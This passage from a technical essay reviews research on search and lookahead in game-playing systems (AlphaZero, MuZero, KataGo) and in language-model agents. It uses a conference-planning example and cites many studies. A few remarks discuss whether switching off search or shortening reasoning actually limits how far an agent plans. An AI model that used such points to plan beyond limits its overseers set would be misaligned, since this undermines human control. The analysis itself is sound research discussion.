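AlphaZero and MuZero also train on the results of their searches, which builds some of the lookahead into the network itself. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the method expert iteration. They describe a fast apprentice, which is a neural network that picks moves without searching, and a slow expert, which is a tree search guided by that network. Each round has three steps:

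1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position to find a stronger move, and the apprentice trains to imitate the results.
3. The improved apprentice guides a new, stronger expert.

They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first expert was a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. After training on about 400,000 of its searches, an apprentice that chose each move with a single pass through its network, without searching, won 87 of 162 games against it.

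Putting that network back into the search produced a player that won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. After further rounds, apprentices comfortably outplayed experts from earlier in training. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex, a champion Hex program, with both using 10,000 simulations per move.

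Anthony and colleagues trained one apprentice network to imitate the expert's chosen move and another to imitate the share of search visits that each move received. The two predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games between them. Visit shares show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the network learns to be most accurate where the choice of move matters.

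AlphaZero and MuZero also train on visit shares, so in the pawn example the policy target is 0.375 for the capture and 0.625 for the quiet move, compared with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. If the network learned this target exactly and the search then ran eight more simulations from the same position, six would go to the quiet move and two to the capture, so the next target would be 0.75 for the quiet move and 0.25 for the capture. With each round, the network needs less search to avoid the mistake, and the search can use its simulations for something else.

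Repeated searches can together look much further ahead than any one of them. Efroni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions and with discounting, each round of training with h-step lookahead multiplies the largest value error by at most γʰ. With γ = 0.9, three rounds of ten-step lookahead reduce the error to at most about 4% of its original size, the same bound as for a single thirty-step lookahead. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) finds that deeper lookahead during training makes learning converge faster, but each step takes more computation.

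Efroni and colleagues prove the result for a learner that updates its values using the improved ones found by the search. If the learner instead bootstraps from its old value function, the error can grow. With γ = 0.9, ten steps of lookahead and one observed reward per target, it can grow by up to 25% in a round. MuZero's value targets on Atari end in a value from the search, but that value is an average over the lines the search visited. The proof requires the value of the best line, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

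Hamrick and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of search the network retains. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero 100%. A variant that looked one step ahead in training and used no search in testing had a median score of 46.7%. Using the full search only to produce policy targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7%. A variant that used search for both purposes in training but not in testing reached 90.3%.

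The searches in training didn't have to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the resulting networks still played reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. In these tasks, much of the ability to plan far ahead came from the value function and many rounds of improvement, and fairly little came from the depth of any one search.

The network does not absorb everything that search provides, though. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Ms. Pac-Man better with search than without it throughout training. In Go, the benefit of longer searches was much larger and also persisted. Hamrick and colleagues likewise found that search during play was important in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the program has to swing a jointed pendulum upright, but it added little in most of the other tasks they studied. An operator who turned off the search to limit how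 far such a system plans would leave in place whatever lookahead the network had absorbed.

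## What happened when game-playing systems searched more than in training

Researchers can test whether search extends planning by giving a trained system a larger search budget than it had in training, without changing its network. In Go, MuZero continued to benefit from searches a hundred times as long as those in training. On Atari and in several simulated control tasks, the gains stopped soon after the search budget exceeded the one used in training, and in some cases the results got worse.

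### Longer searches in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built just before AlphaZero, shows how much search can strengthen a network. With five seconds per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

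That gap is between searching and not searching. AlphaGo Zero already used 1,600 simulations per move in its training games, or about 0.4 seconds per move, so the two ratings don't show how much of the gap came from the longer searches in the rated games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested longer searches by giving the trained AlphaZero and MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, instead of the 0.1 seconds they had in training. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero all the way to 10 seconds. AlphaZero's search contains no model error, so MuZero should have fallen behind as the searches got longer if errors in its learned model had built up.

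The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The two programs have different networks, and MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at the training budget, so a small loss from model error could have gone unnoticed, though a large one would have been obvious.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) report how deep such searches go in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go and on Gomoku, in which a player wins by getting five stones in a row. Training used five imagined steps and 16 simulations per move. With 400 simulations, the search trees in both games had an average depth of about 15 steps, and with more than 10,000 the average was about 30. These depths were three to six times the number of steps used in training, and play in both games continued to improve with more simulations. Using at least 25 times as many simulations only doubled the depth, as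 would be expected when lines of play branch at each step.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) examined how far search can replace training. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, all with search trees of 64 positions. On a 9×9 board, Jones then tested networks saved at various stages of training, using trees of 1 to 512 positions, or up to eight times the training size.

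Larger search trees made the same network much stronger. As the tree grows, each network's strength rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Part of the levelling off is unavoidable because the best of these systems reached perfect play, which no player can improve on.

Jones also found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much search at run time, with no loss of playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. For example, an agent that searched 30 positions per move could match one that searched 450 if it had ten times the training. The reverse also holds as long as the curve hasn't levelled off, so a fixed network that searches fifteen times as much plays as if it had received ten times the training.

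Jones suggests that search can substitute for training because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet. In Hex, an operator can therefore partly make up for limited training by running more search. However, the tests covered a fairly small range of budgets, and every network had trained on complete games of Hex.

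### Atari, control tasks and unfamiliar mazes

MuZero trained on Atari with 50 simulations per decision. When Schrittwieser and colleagues varied this number after training, the average score across all 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little at much larger budgets. MuZero also scored well when it took its actions directly from the policy prior. The researchers explain the contrast with Go by suggesting that the learned model was probably less accurate on Atari.

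The average is a crude measure because a few games dominate it. MuZero scored more than 28,000% of the human level in Time Pilot and about 112% in Freeway, so even if search greatly improved the score in a game like Freeway, the average would barely change.

More search at run time also did not make up for too little search in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations per move and tested them all with 50. A network trained with only six, fewer than the number of possible moves, still learned to play effectively, but the networks trained with more simulations scored far higher.

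Hamrick and colleagues increased the search budget on all eight of their tasks except Go. Their agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per decision, depending on the task, and were tested with up to 625. Search at the training budget improved performance by 7.4 percentage points over no search, but increasing the budget to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points, undoing much of the benefit. With more simulations, scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. There was no overall effect on the other four tasks.

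Guei and colleagues found a similar pattern in three Atari games, using agents trained with 18 simulations. Pong scores stayed the same at every simulation budget, because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands. Moderate increases did no harm in any of the three games, but the extra search was mostly a waste of computation.

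These agents were playing the games they had trained on. An agent that trained on short tasks and then has to manage a long project would also face unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues came closer to that case in one experiment, where they trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from a different maze generator.

With the learned model, extra search produced very small gains up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. Searching with the game's true simulator instead helped more, especially for agents that had seen only a few mazes. But scores levelled off far below what an agent could achieve by training on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

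Together, the experiments suggest that for extra search to help, the world model has to stay accurate along the longer lines of play, the policy prior has to keep the search close to familiar states, and the value function has to give reasonable estimates when the search reaches unfamiliar states anyway.

### The model has to stay accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the model's predictions get worse. They trained MuZero agents on Breakout and two simpler tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned.

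Predictions over very short sequences were almost exact, but the errors grew with each step. They grew even within the unroll length used in training, which was ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout, and even when the actions followed the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

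Guei and colleagues trained an additional network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures and compared the imagined boards and screens with the real ones. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate after a few imagined steps but blurred after 20. Even so, the imagined games stayed close to the real ones throughout. On Atari, the imagined games stayed close only when the model had run for five steps. When it ran continuously from the start of the game, they drifted away, and small moving objects such as the ball in Pong were often blurred or missing.

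MuZero doesn't need an accurate picture to plan well, but Guei and colleagues found that its predicted values and move probabilities also generally became less accurate with more imagined steps.

MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, so larger searches in Gomoku contained a greater share of impossible positions that came after one player had won. Guei and colleagues found that the model's values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

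Longer searches still helped in Go even though the model gets worse with every step. Guei and colleagues explain this by noting that Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by the average of many estimates. Suppose a move's true value is 0.5, and four positions further along have estimates of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Each estimate is off by at least 0.1, but their average is exactly 0.5. In Go, they found that averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much closer to the correct figure than single estimates were.

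Averaging value estimates reduces the error only if the individual errors point in different directions. In Pong, averaging over more steps made almost no difference, which suggests that the model consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the values. Guei and colleagues show that a search will still settle on the best action if the average error shrinks to zero, but they take that condition from their measurements and don't prove that it holds for MuZero.

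Even with an accurate model, searching more usually helped only slightly. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator on the familiar versions of their tasks and again varied the budget. Most tasks now improved with more simulations, but the median gain over the training budget was only about two percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, with scores more than doubling at 625 simulations. Part of that gain probably came from information a player wouldn't have, because the simulator contains the exact time when the ghosts become dangerous again.

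### The policy prior has to keep the search on familiar ground

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a longer search fails even with a perfect model and value function. An agent moves along a chain of states with a reward at the end. At each step, one of its ten possible actions moves it forward, and the other nine leave it permanently stuck with no reward.

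The agent searches by drawing 1,000 plans at random and choosing the one with the highest value. A plan of n steps contains only correct actions with a probability of 1/10ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans is correct is:

1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰

The agent's chance of success is about 63% with three-step plans and about one in ten million with ten-step plans. Looking further ahead makes the agent almost certain to fail because nothing guides the search towards the correct actions. It could have succeeded by looking one step ahead and following the value function.

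MuZero's policy prior steers its search in this way, and the experiments show how much the search depends on it. The breadth-first search that failed in Hamrick and colleagues' tests ignores the prior. It did just as badly with the true simulator as with the learned model, so errors in the model can't explain the failure. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each once and takes the one that leads to the highest estimated value.

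Hamrick and colleagues attribute the failure to the value function, which is less reliable for states that the prior normally keeps the search away from. It will greatly overestimate some of those states, and a search that tries everything will find them.

He et al. found that the prior also steers the search away from errors in the world model. They gave every action the same prior probability and, to isolate the model, replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with an exact model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the original prior, search made limited improvements on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never did better than the prior in Breakout.

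The prior that protects a search also limits what it can discover. If the model is exact, a larger budget can overcome a mistaken prior, as in the pawn example. A learned model, however, makes its worst predictions about the moves that the prior neglects. He and colleagues found that more simulations soon reduced the disadvantage of searching without a prior when the model was exact, but the disadvantage remained with the learned model.

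In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when used to evaluate the better strategies that the same agents learned later. An agent at that stage needed new experience to find those strategies and couldn't have found them just by searching for longer, because its model would have misjudged them.

The objection from game-playing search is therefore weaker for systems with learned models than for systems with exact rules, such as AlphaZero. A longer search with a learned model can improve on behaviour close to what the system already does, but these experiments give much less reason to expect it to find a good strategy unlike anything in its training.

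### The value function has to hold up in unfamiliar states

Chang and colleagues also added search to MR.Q, a system that controls simulated robots and had worked well without search. The original system learns a world model only to form useful internal representations, and it chooses actions directly from a policy network. The added search compares three-step plans, scoring each by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state.

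TD-MPC2 is a system similar to MR.Q, designed to use search from the start. Their world models were about equally accurate, but the same search procedure usually hurt MR.Q and usually helped TD-MPC2. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand up. MR.Q's predictions of how well a plan would turn out were off by about 4 on average, and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet adding search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, on a task with a maximum score of 1,000.

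Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to inflated value estimates. When search controls the robot, the training data contain the actions that search chose. But updating the value function requires an estimate for the action that the policy network would have chosen next, and the data may include nothing similar. The policy network learns to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to pick those the value function overrates. Without data on these actions to correct the error, the inflated estimates enter the next round of training targets.

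With search added, MR.Q overestimated its results in nearly every task. Among these tasks, search helped only in the one with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but it overestimated substantially in the five tasks where its own search made it worse.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained ten value functions instead of two and always used the lowest of the ten estimates. The estimates tend to agree about familiar actions and differ about unfamiliar ones, so taking the lowest makes unfamiliar actions look less attractive. The average scores on four groups of tasks were as follows:

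| Group of tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | Revised system with search and ten value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Gym scores are relative to an older learning method, and the other scores are in thousands of points. The revised system includes a few other small changes, but the number of value functions matters. When Chang and colleagues reduced it to two and kept everything else the same, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 on the DeepMind Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less harm on the DeepMind Control Suite because rewards arrive steadily and a mistake doesn't end the episode early.

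These experiments are only indirect evidence of what happens when someone increases the search budget of a finished system. Chang and colleagues used search to collect training data as well as to choose actions in the tests, so some of the damage happened during training. Their searches were also very short. But the experiments show that a value function can make search harmful even when the world model is fairly accurate.

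### Go programs that lose despite enormous searches

The clearest example of a faulty value function comes from Go, the game in which extra search has otherwise worked best. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learns by playing against itself and searches much as AlphaZero does. It uses the exact rules of the game, so its mistakes can't come from errors in a world model.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo. The most effective one uses a cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

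KataGo measures its search budget in visits, which are roughly equivalent to simulations. With 4,096 visits per move, the researchers estimate, it is already much stronger than the best human players. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, together with the results of later attacks on versions of KataGo that had received extra training as a defence:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
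|---|---|---|
| 2022, patched against a simpler attack | None (network only) | 100% |
| 2022, patched against a simpler attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the patch | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Extra search did protect KataGo to some extent. But increasing the budget from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the attacker's share of wins only from 95.7% to 72%. (The patch made little difference to KataGo's general strength, so the two figures are roughly comparable.)

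The likely reason is that the network makes the same mistake in every position where the search stops before the capture, so averaging thousands of estimates doesn't help. The search detects the danger only when a line of play reaches a position where the network evaluates the stones as lost. With a larger search budget, this happens earlier in the game, sometimes early enough to save the stones.

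KataGo's developer tried to correct the network itself by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained the attacking program further, and the new version won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack too. The researchers then produced another version, which lures KataGo into making a larger, more elongated ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

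The attacks still succeeded less often as KataGo searched more, although some remained more effective than others when it searched a lot. The researchers conclude that the extra training made attacks harder and may have narrowed their range, but did not remove the weakness.

The researchers found these worst cases by training programs to look for them. An ordinary opponent would be very unlikely to produce such a position, and KataGo's results in ordinary games gave no sign of the problem. A test can therefore show that extra search helps in the situations tested but provide little evidence about others.

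In a rough comparison, improving the value function did more against this weakness than increasing the search budget. At 4,096 visits, additional training reduced the attacker's share of wins from 95.7% to 65%, a larger reduction than KataGo got from searching 2,400 times as much without that training. The attacks were not identical, but the researchers had adapted the later one to the newer network, which if anything biases the comparison against training.

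## What plays the part of search in a language-model agent

AlphaZero divides planning among the rules of the game, a trained network and a tree search. In a language-model agent, one network may do all of this in a single stretch of text, or skip parts of it.

Suppose an agent has to organise a one-day conference for 200 people, three months from now. It has to find a venue, invite speakers, sell tickets and stay within a budget, all by sending emails, filling in web forms and editing documents. This might take several thousand actions.

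### Running longer and looking further

The agent is about to email a possible venue. It could use 5,000 tokens to compare opening sentences, check the number of seats and consider whether to ask about parking, all of which concerns the next day or two. Or it could use about 40 tokens to reason that some speakers will need visas, that a visa can take ten weeks, and that the overseas invitations therefore have to go out today, before the email to the venue. This shorter reasoning covers ten weeks and changes what the agent does first.

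The short chain of thought looks further ahead than the long one. An agent looks ahead when it predicts later consequences of something it might do and the prediction affects its choice. If it uses more computation or takes more steps without doing this, it is only running longer.

In a chess search, looking further ahead takes more computation to some extent, because deeper trees need more simulations. In text, there is no fixed relation between the number of tokens and the span of time they describe. Restricting an agent to short chains of thought therefore does not restrict how far ahead it can plan, and an hour of reasoning does not show that it is planning far ahead.

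### Predicting what will happen

Search helped game-playing systems only when their world model, value function and policy prior were good enough, so how much it helps a language-model agent depends on what the agent has in place of each.

The world model is usually the language model itself. Given a description of a situation and a possible action, it can describe the result, such as the next web page, the output of a command or a person's reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on these text world models and finds that their accuracy depends heavily on the setting. After training on recorded examples, a model can predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time in text-based games with a regular structure, but it does markedly worse on an open-ended shopping site. Without such training, even strong models are unreliable, especially about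 changes that happen without any action by the agent.

Even a small error rate per step can make a long run of predictions unreliable. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right and one error spoils everything after it, a run of 100 predictions has only about a 37% chance of being entirely correct.

A conference depends mostly on people and organisations, and nobody can write exact rules for how they behave. Li and colleagues describe a study that compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing users, and many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. An agent that made the same mistake would expect speakers to reply promptly and the caterer to accept late changes. In another study they cover, language models often failed to foresee chains of side effects inside an organisation, where much of the relevant information is hidden.

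A language model can also write a program to serve as the world model. In one system in the survey, a model turned game rules into Python code and ran a Monte Carlo tree search on it. The system matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested, but the method works only where there are rules to write down.

### Judging a result that is months away

AlphaZero learned its value function from the results of millions of finished games. To train a value function for conferences in the same way, a developer would need a great many three-month projects with known results, and each would take three months to run.

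Agents therefore use substitutes. The language model can rate how promising a situation looks, based on whatever information it has about similar projects. The developer can train a separate evaluator, which depends on the outcomes in its training data. The developer can also use an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, but only once there is something to check.

The choice of evaluator can matter a lot. *WebWorld* (2026) describes a world model for web agents. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and an evaluator picks the best predicted outcome. Performance improved substantially when the evaluator compared predictions in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

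*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, finds that a single pass-or-fail result at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by training and testing agents on individual steps. An evaluator that scores individual steps can tell whether a step looks sensible, but that doesn't establish whether the step will lead to a good result three months later.

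### Suggesting what to do

A language model's policy prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. A chess program can list every legal move, so a large enough search eventually tries even the unlikely ones. A language-model agent can't list every possible email, so it can compare only the options the model proposes. If the agent needs a venue and the model never proposes asking a local university for a free lecture hall, comparing hotels for longer won't find that option.

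As with AlphaZero's network, this first guess may already contain some lookahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much a model can do before it writes anything. In their puzzle, several paths of equal length lead out from one starting point. The model receives a list of which points are next to each other and a destination at the end of one path, and has to name the first point on the way there. It can't do this reliably without tracing the whole path.

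After training on the puzzle, GPT-4o did better than guessing on paths of up to five steps, and models trained on five-step paths did better than guessing on paths of up to eight. GPT-5.4, given only a few examples and with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps, the models solved puzzles of twenty steps, the longest they tried. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly finds that a model's internal state contains little information about its later reasoning, except in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern.

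These limits apply to how many dependent steps a model can work through without writing them out, not to how much time the steps cover, so recalling that a visa can take ten weeks is a single step.

### Reasoning in text and choosing among samples

AlphaZero's search procedure is a fixed program that runs before every move. A language-model agent may use any of five procedures in its place, alone or together:

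| Procedure | Does it run longer? | Does it look further ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text before acting | Yes | Only if the text covers later consequences and they affect the choice |
| Sampling several answers and selecting one | Yes, in parallel | Only if the selection depends on predicted consequences |
| Tree search over thoughts or actions | Yes | Yes for actions with predicted results; not necessarily for thoughts |
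| Summarising and continuing | Yes | No, but it can preserve an earlier plan |
| Trying things and correcting course | Yes | Only if the agent can try them on a copy or undo them |

Writing about later consequences plays the part of search only if the agent uses them to decide what to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether models do this in four-in-a-row, played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They had 27 language models play one another. For the 14 models whose complete reasoning they could read, they converted the text into trees of the moves each model had considered.

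GPT-OSS-120B won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same parameters. Across the models, however, the advantage came from considering more candidate moves, not from looking further ahead. The deepest line a model considered averaged 1.8 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Earlier research, using a different method, found that human players looked four to six moves ahead.

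The deeper lines the models did write had almost no effect on their choices. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers put back only the passages about the move's immediate consequences, the choice changed in at most 4.5% of cases. Putting back the deeper lines as well lowered that rate by at most two percentage points.

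In this game, extra reasoning mostly made the models run longer. Other tasks may be different, and Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible if a model's predictions of later positions are unreliable. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a noughts-and-crosses model trained to choose single moves. The model wrote out a plan several moves long and picked the best move, but it misdescribed the board in the same passage, so the written plan was probably not the source of the move.

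Developers can train a model to make better use of its predictions. Li and colleagues describe Dyna-Mind, a method that converts search trees from a real environment into written reasoning, in which the model simulates several options, compares them and decides. The model first learns to imitate this reasoning, then carries out its plans and learns from the results. The first stage resembles expert iteration in Hex.

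Sampling several answers uses the extra computation in parallel. If an agent writes ten conference plans, each with an independent 10% chance of being good, at least one will be good 65% of the time, but the agent still has to recognise it. The agent is looking ahead if it chooses by predicting how each plan would turn out, but not if it just picks the plan that resembles most of the others. Li and colleagues describe a system that writes an imaginary test report for each possible repair to a program, then runs the real tests only on the repair with the best report.

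### Tree search with language models

Tree of Thoughts, an early method, had a language model write several partial solutions to a problem, evaluate them and go back when one failed. RAP, from 2023, used a single model both to propose steps and to predict their results. On block-stacking puzzles, a 33-billion-parameter model using RAP outperformed GPT-4 reasoning in a single chain.

Such a search looks ahead when its branches consist of actions and their results, because each branch is then a possible future. Branches made of thoughts may only be different ways to work on the same problem. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) searches over thoughts, pausing at decision points to compare directions the reasoning could take. It does this because ordinary reasoning models tend to write the next step without considering alternatives.

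DeepMind researchers built a close equivalent of AlphaZero. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the type used for language models on text records of chess and three other games. In chess, this single model predicted the position after a move, listed the legal moves and estimated each move's chance of winning. The researchers then compared two ways of searching with it.

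In external search, a separate program ran a Monte Carlo tree search and called the model for each new position. In chess, the program used no game engine to apply the rules. Search with 100 simulations per move raised the model's rating by 68 Elo points. With 2,000 simulations, the gain was 340 points, so the model with search would be expected to score about 88% of the points in a match against the model without it.

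In internal search, the model wrote out the search itself. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the model to write a tree and then choose a move. It played better when they told it to write larger trees, which shows that a model can learn to search in text. But the trees in these tests went no deeper or wider than those in the training data, so we can't conclude that the model can search further than its training examples did.

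The model simulated games well, predicting the next position correctly 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated chess positions that would never occur in a normal game. It learned to estimate the value of positions by training on evaluations from Stockfish for chess and similar programs for the other games. No equivalent program exists for conferences, and Schultz and colleagues call the design of good value functions for general conversation an open question.

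More recent work has focused on agents that use websites and other tools. Most web agents choose one action at a time and drop the alternatives, but those that *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) classes as tree-search agents keep them and can return to them. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), tree search has significantly improved success rates on standard web tasks. According to *Lookahead-R* (2026), most tree-search methods simulate the agent's reasoning but not what its tools will do, so the agent has to call the real tools to find out, which is expensive. The paper proposes a learned model that predicts whether a call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be.

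In tests on simple web tasks, *WebWorld* found that tree search was only marginally better than a simpler form of lookahead, and concluded that world models are more valuable for producing training data than for search at run time. Few planning papers focus on explicit search. Of the 182 collected for *The Horizon Gap*, nine are mainly about search and 11 about world models. The other 162 are about breaking tasks into smaller ones.

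Even a perfect world model may not help an agent that uses it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before committing to them, on tasks that included Sokoban and controlling a robot arm. With access to the copy, average success rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, stayed the same for one model and fell by four to eight points for the other six.

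GPT-5 used the copy in only about a fifth of the tasks. It benefited in some of them, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. But when Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate every action before taking it, average results got worse on every task. Agents often misread the simulations or kept making new plans without acting on any of them. AlphaZero can't fail this way, because a fixed program determines what to simulate and how the results affect the move. Models newer than GPT-5 may be better at using simulations, especially if developers train them for it.

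### Continuing, trying and correcting

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and the record of a three-month project would not fit. Many agents therefore summarise what has happened, clear most of the text and continue from the summary. As *The Horizon Gap* points out, the number of steps in a task and the size of the context window are independent, so an agent that repeats this process can work through a long task with a short window.

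The loop lets the agent run for longer and can preserve a plan, but it adds no lookahead of its own. If the summary from week one includes a reminder to check the visas in week six, the agent will still benefit from the prediction it made at the start. The main risk is that the summary leaves something out, and one study in the survey found that general-purpose summaries drop details that later steps need. If the summaries are good enough, each stretch of work between them could be as short as a training episode, even though the project is far longer.

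Trying things and correcting course depends least on prediction. In software, an agent can try a repair on a copy of the program, run the tests and discard the copy if they fail. For any consequence the tests can detect, this is as good as looking ahead with a perfect world model. With the conference, the agent has to act without a trial run. It can't unsend 200 invitations, and it may lose the deposit if it changes the venue. Some feedback also comes too late. If the tickets are too expensive, the agent may not find out until week ten. Correction works well for mistakes that show up quickly and are easy to reverse, but many mistakes in a three-month project show up late or are hard to reverse.

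### Knowledge from text, and plans with few steps

Pretraining is one of two advantages that language models have over AlphaZero and MuZero. The training target is only the next token, but the text describes projects that lasted months or years, including their delays and failures. From handbooks, histories and project reports, a model can learn that speakers drop out and visas take weeks, even if no episode of its reinforcement learning lasted more than an hour. MuZero, by contrast, could learn about Go only by playing it. However, pretraining covers only what people chose to write down, mostly about projects run by humans, and it doesn't test the model on the results of its own decisions.

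The other advantage is that a language model can state a plan at any level of detail. For AlphaZero, a step is always one move. The agent can divide the planning of the conference into twelve weekly steps or into four stages, such as booking, invitations, ticket sales and final arrangements. With three options at each step, there are 531,441 possible twelve-step plans but only 81 four-stage plans, few enough for a model to write out and compare. OptionZero did something similar on Atari, but its jumps covered only a few actions at a time. Li and colleagues describe TheoryCoder, which searches over abstract actions and works out the details only when it needs them.

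Coarser descriptions let an agent look further ahead, with some loss of accuracy. *WebWorld* could search five steps ahead when it described the predicted pages in plain language, but only two when it wrote out their full code, because longer searches did not fit in the context window. WebDreamer, another web agent that Li and colleagues review, did about as well with plain-language descriptions as with full pages over short spans, but the plain-language version got worse faster than the others as the span grew.

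A coarse step can also hide an obstacle that ruins the plan. "Book a venue" looks like one step, but it can't be done if every hall in the city is taken. According to *The Horizon Gap*, plans that an agent makes before interacting with its environment routinely violate constraints, and one remedy is to plan the whole task at the start and revise the plan when something goes wrong. In one study in the survey, agents that did this on well-defined data lookup and processing tasks were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used between a third and a half of the tokens. A conference is much less predictable, so an agent organising one would probably have to revise its plan more often.

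## Experiments with language models run past their training length

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually cap the number of tokens or turns it may use on each task. A turn is one action by an agent and its result. After training, anyone who runs the model can raise the cap. The model has extrapolated if it then does better than it did at any length used in training.

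Results vary widely. One small model kept improving on mathematics problems as its attempts grew to 32 times their training length, while another failed completely at four times its training length.

### Why continuing to reason stops helping

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to let the model keep writing. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why this usually helps little. First, the model is rewarded in training only if it reaches an answer within the length limit, so it learns to finish in time and keeps stopping at about the same length even when the limit is raised. Second, if it does continue, it must build on a longer stretch of its own reasoning than any in training, and the text tends to become wordy and repetitive.

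Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with four billion parameters, shows the first effect. It can take in 262,144 tokens, but on competition mathematics it finished more than 99% of its attempts within 16,000. Developers seldom publish the length cap they used in training, so Wu and colleagues infer from this behaviour that the cap for this model was about 16,000 tokens.

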